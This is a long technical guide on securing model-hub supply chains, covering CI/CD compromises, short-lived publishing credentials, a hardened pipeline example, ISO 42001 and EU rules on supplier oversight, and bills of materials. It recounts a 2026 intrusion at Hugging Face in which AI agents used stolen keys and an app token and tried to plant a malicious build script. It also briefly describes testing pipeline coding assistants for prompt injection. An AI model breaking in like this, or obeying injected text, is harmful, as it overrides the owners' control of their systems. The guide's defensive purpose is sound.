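The accounts differ on how the scanner reached LiteLLM. Snyk blames a poisoned GitHub action, while BoostSecurity connects the attack to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a different build service that does not run GitHub actions. NopalCyber (2026) writes that the pipeline installed Trivy without pinning its version, which fits BoostSecurity's account. If that is right, pinning every GitHub action would not have helped LiteLLM. Teams also need to pin the programs their scripts install.

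To find out whether a pipeline was exposed, the team has to search its build logs for the dates and versions involved. Checking installed versions today will not show this, because a runner that used Trivy 0.69.4 in March no longer exists. NopalCyber advises treating as compromised every credential that the exposed jobs could read.

Scanners, including the model scanners discussed earlier, need to read files but not publish packages, so each should run in a job without credentials and pass on only its findings.

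### The source-control step of the July 2026 intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to reach its pipeline. The private-network key they had stolen was tagged for build automation. According to Delinea, this tag let their devices into the internal build network, which gave them a route to the connector for the source-control system.

The agents next used a stolen credential for a GitHub App, an integration that acts on an organisation's repositories under its own permissions, to create an access token. This happened at 23:08 UTC on 12 July, according to *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the timeline by the security company Intelliway. According to trackr.live, the token allowed them to change code, create pull requests, write issues and read pipeline runs in a small number of internal repositories.

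The list does not include the separate permission that GitHub requires for changing workflow files. However, a workflow usually runs scripts from the repository, which anyone who can change code can also change. The agents opened a pull request to trigger the pipeline and tried to introduce a malicious build script, but Hugging Face's execution policies blocked it.

According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and its published packages and container images matched the expected checksums. Hugging Face, the victim, did the review itself, and the finding of no unauthorised commits or branches is hard to reconcile with the pull request, which normally needs a branch with at least one new commit. The finding may cover only changes that the agents got into the code Hugging Face uses, or the agents may have reused an existing branch.

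A review of code changes does not show whether anyone has read the code. A token that can change code can also read it, so an organisation that has leaked such a token should treat its source code, and any secrets in it, as exposed. Reviewers should compare commits with the platform's audit log, because whoever creates a commit can put any author's name on it.

An app with write access to code and pull requests may be able to merge its own changes unless the repository's rules prevent it. The main branch should therefore require a person to approve changes, including those to workflow files and build scripts. Automated dependency updates will then wait for a reviewer, which is an acceptable delay for a repository that publishes models.

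### Short-lived credentials by identity exchange

A CI/CD job doesn't need a stored token if the hub can verify the job's identity. This method uses the OpenID Connect standard, and PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* (2023) announced it for Python packages.

1. Someone who controls the repository on the hub registers a trust rule there. The rule names the pipeline that may publish, for example the GitHub repository that holds the training code.
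2. The running job asks its build platform for an identity token. This is a signed statement of facts about the job, called claims, such as its source repository and branch. It also names its audience, the service that should accept it.
3. The job sends the identity token to the hub, which checks the signature and compares the claims with the rule.
4. If they match, the hub returns a short-lived access token, and the job uses it to upload.

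Hugging Face has accepted uploads this way since 8 June 2026, from GitHub, GitLab and other build systems that can issue such identity tokens. The access token Hugging Face issues lasts an hour and covers one repository. In its working example, *published-from-gitlab*, every push to the main branch of a GitLab project publishes a folder to the hub without a stored token. A job can also use the exchange to read access-restricted models that the user has permission to open.

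PyPI's tokens last only 15 minutes, but PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that each token is valid for every project whose rule matches the job, so a workflow that releases ten packages may get one token for all ten. PyPI also checks the numeric ID of the GitHub account that owns the source repository, so someone who registers an abandoned account name fails the check because the new account has a different ID.

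npm supports identity exchange too. According to npm's documentation, trust rules created since 3 September 2026 allow staged publishing by default, in which a release waits for approval, and the owner decides whether to permit direct publishing as well. A team that publishes models on ModelScope or a smaller hub should assume that it needs a stored token until that hub's documentation shows otherwise.

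The conditions in the trust rule matter as much as the token's lifetime. GitHub requires at least one condition for access to cloud services, so that untrusted repositories can't obtain credentials. One condition is rarely enough for publishing. If a rule names only the source repository, anyone with a developer's stolen login can add a workflow on a new branch and publish from it. The rule should also name the workflow, and the branch or release environment, where the hub allows this.

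Identity exchange does not protect a job from the code it runs, because any step in a job with the `id-token: write` permission can request an identity token. wshoffner.dev's *Anatomy of a GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Targeting MCP Repos* describes a 2026 pull request that proposed a new "validation" workflow. The workflow would have created an identity token on every push and pull request and sent it to another organisation's server. The maintainer noticed that the project had nothing for the workflow to validate, and closed the request. Whether the recipient could publish with such a token depends on the token's audience, since a hub should refuse one meant for another service. Reviewers should still question any new workflow that asks for `id-token: write`.

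The setup takes an hour or two for each repository. If the job's claims don't match the rule, the hub issues no access token and the upload fails. Teams sometimes keep the old token as a fallback, but they should delete it after the first successful release. An attacker who steals a forgotten token can upload without matching the rule, as happened to Ultralytics.

### Other controls and what they cost

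Workflows should pin actions by full commit hash. A workflow that refers to `@v2` runs whatever the publisher's tag points to, and the tj-actions and Trivy attackers both moved tags. Pinning adds maintenance, since somebody has to accept each update. Tools can propose the new hashes, but a reviewer must check that each one belongs to a release in the original repository, because GitHub also accepts the hash of a commit that exists only in a fork. A pinned action can still call another action by tag or download the latest version of a program.

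Packages need the same treatment, with a lock file that lists their checksums. Some installers can also block packages newer than a chosen age. A delay of even one day would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases.

**Jobs from outside contributors should not receive secrets.** When a pull request comes from a fork (an outsider's copy of the repository), GitHub withholds secrets from the ordinary workflows it triggers. Workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` run with the project's own permissions and secrets, which is dangerous if they then run the contributor's code. An outsider can exploit this by changing a build script, without editing the workflow. Withholding secrets means that tests which need a private model can't run until a maintainer has read the change.

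Coding assistants in pipelines need the same limits. *GitInject* (2026) tests assistants that run with elevated permissions while reviewing pull requests and sorting bug reports. It creates temporary GitHub repositories and triggers real workflow runs to check for prompt injection, an attack in which text in a contribution redirects the assistant. An assistant that reads outsiders' text should be able to comment but not to change code or publish.

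Testing and releasing should be separate jobs, so that each runs on its own machine and only the release job can publish. The release job should run as few actions and packages as possible and should not use the test job's cache. Separating the jobs makes runs a few minutes longer because files have to move between machines and packages have to be installed again.

Teams can require a named person to approve each release. On GitHub, they do this by assigning the publishing job to an "environment" with protection rules, though not every plan offers required approval for private repositories. GitHub recommends protection rules for publishing, for example to limit which branches and tags can release. Administrators can skip the rules by default, so the team should turn that option off. Approval delays urgent releases, and reviewers who see dozens of requests a day are likely to stop reading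 them, so it works best for a handful of releases a month.

### One pipeline, before and after

Suppose a team downloads a text classifier from the hub, tests it, fine-tunes it (trains it further on the team's own data) and publishes the result. The team's workflow has one job, which runs on every push and, through `pull_request_target`, on every pull request. The job runs a security scanner referenced by tag, installs the newest packages, and loads the classifier from `main` with the remote-code flag on. It then fine-tunes the classifier and uploads it with a write token that covers all the team's repositories. The publishers of the scanner, the packages and the classifier can steal that token, and so can anyone who opens a pull request.

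The team replaces this with three jobs. The first scans, tests and trains, using pinned versions and no hub token. The second checks the output folder against the expected files and tensor shapes, as described earlier for isolated jobs. The third publishes. If the classifier needed a token to download, a separate fetching job would hold it. These are the settings that matter most:

```yaml
on: [push, pull_request]
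permissions: {}

jobs:
  train:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@<full 40-character hash>
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt
      # scan, test, train, then save the output folder

  check:
    needs: train
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    # compare file names, tensor shapes and checksums

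  publish:
    needs: check
    if: github.event_name == 'push' && github.ref == 'refs/heads/main'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: release
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    # exchange the identity token, then upload the checked folder
```

The line `permissions: {}` removes every job's default permissions, and each job gets back only those it needs. On the hub, the trust rule names this source repository and, if possible, the `release` environment. GitHub's settings restrict that environment to the `main` branch and require approval from a second person, who sees the test results, the checksums and the base model's commit hash.

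If the workflow runs 30 times a day and the team publishes twice a month, the write token used to be present in about 900 runs a month. Now only two runs a month have a publishing credential, which lasts at most an hour and can change only one repository.

| What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's publisher adds malicious code | It steals the write token | The pinned revision doesn't change, and the job has no hub token |
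| An attacker moves the scanner's tag | The scanner steals the write token | The pinned scanner doesn't change |
| An outsider submits an altered build script | The script steals the write token | The script runs without secrets |
| A malicious package gets into the training job | It steals the token and can alter the weights | It can still alter the weights |
| Someone steals a developer's login | A new workflow can steal the token | The attacker still needs a second person's approval |

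The fourth row describes the largest remaining risk. Code in the training job can change the model's behaviour without changing any file name or tensor shape, and the approver will see nothing wrong. Lock files and a waiting period make this less likely. For an important model, the team can also train it twice on separate machines and compare test results, though this doubles the computation and may miss a change that appears only on rare inputs.

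Before relying on the new pipeline, the team should try to publish from a test branch and confirm that both GitHub and the hub block the attempt. It should then publish one real release, revoke the old write token on the hub and remove it from GitHub's secret store.

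## What ISO 42001 and regulators require of supplier oversight

A team that pins its model revisions, isolates its loading jobs and limits what its access tokens can do may still have to prove that it oversees the hub and the publishers of its models. A customer may ask for a certificate, or a bank's supervisor may ask how the bank chose a model. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets out what this oversight involves, as do several laws and some supervisors' guidance. Their drafters rarely had model hubs in mind, so it is hard to apply terms like "supplier" and "agreement" to a stranger who shared a file for free.

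### A management system that auditors can certify

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services built on AI systems (ISO, 2023). National bodies republish it under their own numbers. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is identical to the international text, and iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) is the Slovenian adoption of a European edition.

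A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting. An organisation that uses a model hub plans by assessing the risk of loading strangers' files and choosing controls. It then runs the controls, checks whether they work and corrects the ones that don't.

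BSI, the British standards body, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a certifiable framework. An outside certification body audits the organisation and, if satisfied, issues a certificate, normally for three years with a shorter audit each year. A separate 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these certification bodies. The certificate covers the organisation's management system and does not approve any model, dataset or publisher.

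### How far an organisation may choose its controls

The standard has two main parts. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements for the management system itself. Annex A lists 38 reference controls, and an organisation decides which of them it needs. Clause 6.1.3 sets out how it decides:

1. It assesses its AI risks and chooses how to treat each one.
2. It works out which controls the treatment needs, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing.
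3. It adds controls of its own where Annex A is not enough.
4. It writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
5. It writes a treatment plan, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

An organisation can justify excluding a control if its risk assessment shows that the control is unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. A company that only runs finished models and never prepares data could leave out the control on data preparation. It would struggle to justify leaving out the control on suppliers if all its models came from a hub.

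Even a successful exclusion would not remove the duty, because the Statement of Applicability covers only controls and clause 8.1 is a requirement. Under that clause, the organisation must control "externally provided processes, products or services" that are relevant to its AI management system. A downloaded model is an externally provided product, even if it was free.

Step 3 matters more to hub users than Annex A's list, because Annex A does not mention pickle files, commit hashes or access tokens. A rule such as "no production system sets the remote-code flag" is the organisation's own control and belongs in the Statement beside the standard ones. If a team needs an exception, the record should name the manager who accepted the risk.

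Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control, using "should" where Annex A uses "shall". An organisation doesn't have to justify departing from the guidance. The organisation also sets the boundaries of its own management system under clause 4.3, so a certificate may cover one product or department and leave out the research group that downloads most of the models.

### The controls that bear on model hubs

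The last column below lists the records that would best show an auditor that each control works in practice. The standard does not prescribe these records.

| Clause or control | What the organisation must do | Useful evidence for a hub user |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 Externally provided products | Control those that are relevant to its management system | Approval records, and settings that make production load only from the internal mirror |
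| A.10.2 Allocating responsibilities | Divide them between itself, partners, suppliers, customers and third parties | For each model, the publisher, hub and library makers, and who checks what |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Have a process to keep its use of their products in line with its own approach to responsible AI | The rules for accepting publishers, and a request that somebody refused under them |
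| A.10.4 Customers | Consider their expectations and needs | Product documents that state the model's limits |
| A.4.3 and A.4.4 Data and tooling resources | Document the data and tools its AI systems use | An inventory that includes models, datasets and loading libraries |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define how it monitors, repairs, updates and supports the system | A security advisory, with the date on which the team installed the fix |
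| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Logs that show which revision was running at a given time |
| A.7.3 and A.7.5 Acquiring data and recording provenance | Document how it obtained and selected data, and record where the data came from | The dataset's source, revision and later changes |
| A.8.4 Communicating incidents | Have a plan for telling users | The plan, a current contact list and notes from a rehearsal |

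The guidance on several of these controls fits hubs better than the controls' titles suggest. For A.4.4, it includes machine-learning models in "tooling resources", so a downloaded model belongs in the inventory along with the software that loads it. For A.4.3, it suggests recording when somebody last changed the data. For A.7.5, a provenance record can include a transfer of control over the data. On a hub, this happens when a repository moves to another account, and a stranger may then be able to claim the old address.

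ISO 42001's guidance on suppliers, B.10.3, covers organisations that source datasets, models or software libraries, or buy whole AI systems. An organisation should base its selection rules, requirements and monitoring on what each supplier provides and how much risk this brings. It should also document how it builds suppliers' components into its own systems. A bank therefore need not check a small classifier used in an isolated test as thoroughly as a large model used in its customer service.

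The guidance is weakest on the attacks that matter most for model hubs. Its examples of security threats specific to AI are data poisoning, stealing a model and reconstructing its training data. These are only examples, but a team that copied them into its risk assessment would miss code that runs when a model is loaded. Its suggested contents for event logs include the time of use, the data the system processed and any abnormal outputs, but not which files a program loaded or from where. A hub user should also log those files and their sources.

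Annex D of ISO 42001 recommends combining it with ISO/IEC 27001, the general information security standard, whose controls on access and suppliers cover much of what ISO 42001 leaves out. An organisation already certified to ISO 27001 can extend its supplier process to model hubs and publishers, which avoids keeping two sets of records that may conflict.

An auditor can test all this by tracing one production model and asking for its inventory entry, approval, scan result and the name of whoever accepted any exception. The commit hash on the server should match the one in the record. An approval dated after the first production use shows that the process didn't control that deployment. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals, so the organisation should have found such problems itself.

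### Which laws cover a hub user

ISO 42001 binds only organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract. Four sets of binding EU rules can apply to someone who loads models from a hub, and most cover only certain sectors or products.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires of a hub user | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial entities | Keep a register of contracts for technology services, include certain terms in them, and manage the risk of its own systems | Since 17 January 2025 |
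| NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Manage the security of direct suppliers and of the systems it acquires or develops | Through national laws, which were due by 17 October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products sold in the EU | Exercise due diligence over components from third parties | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
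| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system secure against tampering, including with pre-trained components | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | The same providers, and those who supply them | Make a written agreement on information and assistance | The same dates |

Under **DORA**, a financial entity remains fully responsible for its obligations, whatever services it buys. Article 28 requires the register and, for services that support critical or important functions, a plan for leaving the supplier. Article 30 lists the terms that contracts must include. The Act defines technology services as digital and data services provided on an ongoing basis. A paid hub plan, or a model that the hub runs for the customer, easily fits that definition, but a single file that an engineer downloaded once does not.

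A model file downloaded from a public hub is part of the bank's systems, so DORA's rules on managing technology risk apply to it. One of DORA's technical standards, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, requires financial entities to track third-party libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical or important functions. This clearly covers the library that loads the model. It is less clear whether it covers the model's weights, but a bank that tracks only the library would have an incomplete record of the third-party components it uses.

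Article 21 of NIS2 covers security in an organisation's relationships with its "direct suppliers or service providers", and it is debatable whether an anonymous publisher on a model hub is one. The article also covers security in acquiring, developing and maintaining systems, which doesn't depend on having a relationship with a supplier. Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU member state's own law sets the details.

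The **Cyber Resilience Act** has the clearest rules on free components. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence over third-party components, expressly including free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A recital (explanatory text that guides interpretation) lists suitable checks, such as whether a component gets regular security updates, whether vulnerability databases list flaws in it, and whether it needs further testing. Manufacturers must also report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainer.

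The Act defines software as computer code, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on the argument that weights are only data, since the product as a whole still has to be secure. The argument is also weak if the repository contains Python files.

More rules may follow from the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a January proposal on the security of technology supply chains. A proposal imposes no duties, so an organisation should follow its progress but not list it as a requirement.

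### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems. These systems include those used for hiring or assessing people's creditworthiness (Annex III) and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). A company that builds a hiring tool around a downloaded model and offers it under its own name is the provider of that tool. A company can also become a provider under Article 25(1) by changing the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

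*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, entered into force on 27 July, and left the Act's general application date unchanged. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Guides written before July may still show earlier dates. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists the versions of the Act, so a compliance record should state which one it relies on.

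Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must, where appropriate, address attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. This covers a tampered dataset or model from a hub, whether or not the provider paid for it.

Under the Omnibus's amendment to Article 42, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its accuracy or robustness requirements. Recital 19 explains that the Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule and that the amendment makes it easier to find.

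Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies something for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. *Article 25* from the British law firm Mishcon de Reya preserves the earlier wording, which listed AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, adds "AI model" to that list.

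The same paragraph still exempts third parties that make "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models" publicly available under a free and open-source licence. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. The exemption therefore covers the publisher of a free tokenizer or evaluation tool but not the publisher of a free language model.

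The better reading of the amendment is that the exemption still covers free models that do only one job, such as a classifier, but this is uncertain. The first sentence of the paragraph now names AI models separately from components, so one could argue that a model is no longer a component and that the exemption doesn't cover it. However, the drafters would not have needed to exclude general-purpose models from the exemption unless models in general could fall within it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* supports this reading by referring to "AI components other than general-purpose AI models". No court has applied the new wording to high-risk systems, because the duties have not started.

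Two other exceptions are easy to confuse with this one. The Act as a whole does not apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences, but Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception is limited and excludes prohibited and high-risk systems, so a company cannot escape the high-risk duties by building on free software. Under Article 25(2), a company that turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one can demand documentation and help from the original provider, unless that provider has clearly specified that nobody should make such a change. Reviewers should look for such a statement on the model card or the hosted application's page.

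Under Annex IV of the Act, the provider's technical documentation must also describe any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties and how the provider integrated or modified them. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form, but they still have to know which model they used.

ISO 42001 does not by itself satisfy any of these requirements. The Act presumes that a system complies if it meets harmonised standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal, and adopting ISO 42001 as a European standard does not by itself meet that condition. Recital 2 of the Omnibus gives the slow preparation of standards as one reason for the changes.

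### Supervisors' guidance and the NIST framework

In June 2023 the three main US federal banking regulators issued joint guidance on third-party relationships. It covers planning, choosing a supplier, the contract, monitoring and ending the relationship, and banks should take more care over the activities that matter most. Its definition of a relationship is broad enough that one can exist without a contract or payment. A US bank therefore cannot assume that a free model falls outside its third-party programme just because it signed no contract.

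The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Its statement SS2/21, which has applied since March 2022, covers outsourcing and other third-party arrangements. Its statement on model risk, SS1/23, may matter more for a downloaded model. SS1/23 applies to banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital, and in it the PRA expects them to validate external models to the same standards as their own. A bank can test how a downloaded model performs, but without the training data it may be unable to judge how the model was built, and it should record that limit.

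Supervisors use guidance when they examine a firm, even though it is not law, and they can revise it without new legislation. The firm's records should therefore include the version and date of the guidance it followed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Any organisation can use it, and nobody certifies compliance with it. It describes outcomes to achieve, and several concern third parties:

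- **Govern 6** calls for policies on the risks of third-party software and data, and plans for handling failures in high-risk third-party systems.
- **Map 4** covers identifying the risks of every component, including third-party ones.
- **Manage 3** covers monitoring third-party resources, and specifically the pre-trained models that an organisation builds on.

Manage 3 fits a hub user's situation more closely than anything in Annex A of ISO 42001, because it covers continuous monitoring of pre-trained models after the first download. An organisation seeking ISO certification can adopt it as an additional control.

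### A free component with no contract

Suppose a lender builds a tool to assess applicants' creditworthiness and uses a free classifier from a hub to sort the transactions on their bank statements. The university group that published the classifier under an open-source licence promises no support and doesn't know the lender exists. The lender's auditor asks how the lender oversees this supplier.

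The lender could argue that the group is not a supplier, because it sold nothing and its licence, like most open-source licences, disclaims any warranty. ISO 42001's guidance seems to assume a commercial relationship when it tells organisations to "require the supplier to take corrective actions" if a component performs badly. The lender has no power to require anything from the group. Under Recital 89 of the AI Act, publishers of free components should not have value-chain duties imposed on them, and DORA's register lists only contracts.

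This reading does not justify doing nothing. ISO 42001 does not define "supplier", and its guidance lists datasets, models and software libraries as examples of what suppliers provide, without mentioning payment. Clause 8.1 applies to the classifier whether or not the lender calls the group a supplier. The Cyber Resilience Act's due-diligence rule explicitly covers software that nobody supplies commercially, although it would apply to the lender only if the lender sold the tool as a product. The exemption in Article 25(4) of the AI Act releases the publisher from the written agreement but does not release the lender from Article 15.

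For the classifier, the legal position is close to a stricter reading that puts the whole duty on the lender because somebody must be responsible and the publisher is not. That reading is too broad as a general rule, because the exemption excludes general-purpose language models. If the lender replaced the classifier with a free model of that kind, the lender and the model's publisher would need a written agreement with each other from December 2027.

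It is unclear how such agreements would work in practice for open models. A large company might offer standard terms, but a small research group might never answer. Article 53 of the Act exempts publishers of most open general-purpose models from giving technical documentation to companies that build on them, so a publisher could have no general duty to document its model and still need an agreement with each provider of a high-risk system that uses it. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts, but the paragraph that allows this still lists only tools, services, components and processes, although the Omnibus added models to the paragraph before it.

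The stricter reading also leaves out the hub, which has terms of service and, for paying customers, a contract. The lender can ask the hub about account security, scanning and incident notices, even though it can't ask the classifier's developers for anything. The hub still won't vouch for the files.

The most workable position is to treat the university group as a supplier when assessing risk and to assume that it has promised nothing. Under A.10.2 the lender records the parties and their responsibilities, and the entry for the group reads "none accepted". Each thing that a contract would normally provide then needs a replacement from the lender's own side:

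| What a contract would normally provide | What the lender can do without one |
|---|---|
| Notice before the product changes | Load by commit hash, so that no change arrives unannounced |
| Continued supply | Keep an approved copy on the internal mirror |
| A warranty against malicious code | Scan the files, and open them in an isolated job |
| Security fixes | Watch for advisories, and have an engineer who can replace the model |
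| Documentation | Use the model card, and test the model on the lender's own data |
| A right to audit | Read the repository's files and history |

Some of these replacements are better than a contractual promise. A pinned hash prevents an unannounced change, whereas a notice clause only lets the lender hold the supplier responsible for one. The replacement for documentation is the weakest. If the lender can't learn how the group trained the classifier, and its tests can't make up for this, it may be unable to show that its tool meets the high-risk requirements. It should then choose another model, train its own, or pay a company to supply and support one under contract.

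The licence also needs checking, because the Act's exemptions depend on a free and open-source licence. Some models on hubs have licences that limit commercial use or exclude certain users, and these models may not qualify even if their weights are open.

### What a certificate is worth

Many security engineers object that certificates show process and not security, and the text of ISO 42001 gives them good grounds. The organisation chooses the scope, assesses its own risks and selects its own controls. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the standard "light on detail" and not prescriptive. According to Danish Standards, the standard does not look at the details of specific AI applications. Its definitions include a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

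In principle, an organisation could hold an ISO 42001 certificate even if all its servers loaded models with the remote-code flag on, as long as its risk assessment rated that risk as acceptable and a manager signed off on it.

Defenders of certification can reply that the auditor can reject such an assessment, because clause 6.1.2 requires a method that gives "consistent, valid and comparable results". Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls work, and clause 10.2 requires it to find and remove the causes of failures. A scan also covers only one revision on one day, while a process should catch later revisions, staff departures and tokens that nobody cancelled. Several weaknesses in the July 2026 intrusion were of the kind a process should catch, such as a long-lived key and a single credential for every cluster.

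Hugging Face's security documentation has advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines how a company's controls operated over a period. A customer who had relied on that report would not have learned about the weaknesses in this incident, a worker that read local files and a missing rule against privileged pods. SOC 2 is a different scheme from ISO 42001, and one breach proves little about either. Comparing incidents at certified and uncertified organisations would give better evidence.

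A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that somebody reviews risks and keeps records, and weak evidence that a particular file is safe to load. It should count for more when a hub or a paid vendor presents it than when a user relies on its own, because outsiders can't inspect the hub's internal controls but a user can test its own settings directly. When a supplier offers one, the customer should ask for:

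- the scope statement, to see whether it covers the service that the customer uses, including the systems that process uploads
- the Statement of Applicability, with the reasons for any exclusions
- the name of the certification body and of the national body that accredits it
- the date of the last audit, and whether it came before or after any known breach
- the results of a recent independent security test, which no management-system certificate includes

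## Overseeing a hub through a supplier file and regular checks

ISO 42001 and the laws that require supplier oversight mostly let the organisation decide what form it takes. One practical form is a supplier file, which records what a supplier provides, what could go wrong, the checks made so far and what to do if the supplier fails. An organisation can only open files on suppliers it knows about, and few know every model, dataset, loading library and hub account in use.

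### Finding what is in use

Each of the three main places to look has gaps, so a team should search all of them and compare the results.

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and configuration files | Names of models and datasets, missing revisions, the remote-code flag | Names that a program reads from a database or a user types in |
| Network logs | Every machine that contacts a hub, including ones nobody registered | Usually the model's name, because the traffic is encrypted |
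| Local caches | The exact repositories and revisions on each machine | Emptied caches and files that somebody copied elsewhere |

A code search can start with loading functions such as `from_pretrained` and `load_dataset`. Nguyen and colleagues traced how the names of flagged models reach such functions in 1,156 Python files from public projects. Among transformers users, the most common pattern with the name inside the call occurred 121 times, and the most common pattern with the name first stored in a variable occurred 115 times. The search should therefore also cover any text in the form `account/name`, including in configuration files.

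Hugging Face's libraries keep each download in a folder named after its repository, such as `models--openai--privacy-filter`, with a subfolder for each commit hash. A script can collect these folder names from every laptop and server without opening a model. Lock files and container images show which loading libraries are installed. The team can find hub accounts by comparing the hub's member list with the staff list and by searching the company's mail system for the hub's registration messages. The mail search also finds personal accounts opened with a work address.

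### Recording it in a bill of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can describe models and datasets, CycloneDX since version 1.5 and SPDX since 3.0. A team should use whichever its customers or existing tools already accept.

Tools that generate these lists from a lock file will find transformers but not the models it loads by name, so the team has to add those from its approval records. Suppose the lender from the earlier example, which sorts bank transactions with a university group's free classifier, has since fine-tuned it. The CycloneDX entry could look like this:

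```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "lender/transaction-classifier",
  "version": "2026-11",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "<checksum of the weights>" }
  ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "university-group/classifier",
      "version": "<full 40-character hash>",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/university-group/classifier@<full hash>"
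    }]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "lender:loading-library", "value": "transformers <version>" },
    { "name": "lender:remote-code-flag", "value": "off" }
  ]
}
```

The `purl` field holds a package URL, a standard identifier for a component. The `ancestors` field names the model the lender started from. Without that field, a warning about the university's classifier would not lead anyone to the lender's own version.

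### How flagged models reach other products

Nguyen and colleagues' study of 16,977 flagged models shows why the inventory should include each model's ancestors. They searched GitHub for each flagged model's exact name and noted which matching projects also publish packages. On Hugging Face, they used base-model tags to find the models' parents and children, and they searched the code of Spaces.

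| Route | Flagged models involved | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images, from 111 repositories |
| Trained from another model | 3,765 (22.2%) | 530 parent models; 57 cases in which the parent was flagged too |
| Used to train another model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, 43 of them flagged |
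| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because they count mentions, and a mention doesn't prove that anyone loads the model. The most-mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny Hugging Face test model that projects mainly use in their CI/CD pipelines.

In other respects the figures understate the exposure. The search covered only public code, and a publisher can leave out the base-model tag. The count of 43 flagged derived models is probably low as well. Most of the 24 models trained from the sentiment classifier distilbert-student had not been scanned, and only four had moved to safetensors. Those 24 account for 11,925 of the 22,963 downloads of all the derived models, so over half of this exposure comes from one popular parent.

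The Hugging Face plugin in activepieces, an automation product, refers to the same classifier, and the project publishes container images built from that code. A company that installed one of these images would not find the model's name by searching its own source code, so it should ask its software vendors for a bill of materials that includes models.

### Ranking suppliers by what their failure would do

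Most teams don't have time to keep a full file on every publisher. To choose which ones need it, they can ask three questions about each supplier and use the highest answer as its rank. This works better than ranking by spending, since most publishers and loading libraries are free.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the supplier's code run? | Nowhere, or only in an isolated job | On internal systems without customer data | In production, or beside publishing credentials |
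| What happens if its product fails or disappears? | An experiment stops | Staff do the work by hand until they replace it | A service to customers stops |
| What private data does it hold? | None | Staff names and e-mail addresses | Private models, datasets or tokens |

For the lender, transformers ranks high because it runs inside the credit service. The hub also ranks high because it holds the lender's private models. The university group ranks medium because staff could sort transactions by hand for a few weeks.

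The group's rank depends on the classifier being in safetensors and the remote-code flag staying off. The file should state that condition, because turning the flag on raises the rank to high. Otherwise, a team could rank a supplier low because of a control and later remove the control without realizing that this raises the rank.

High- and medium-ranked suppliers need a full file, with a quarterly review for high-ranked suppliers and a yearly review for medium-ranked ones. For the rest, the inventory entry is enough.

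### Three files side by side

The lender's three files could read as follows. The contract terms and deadlines are invented.

| Field | Hub: Hugging Face, enterprise contract | Publisher: university group, no contract | Loading library: transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
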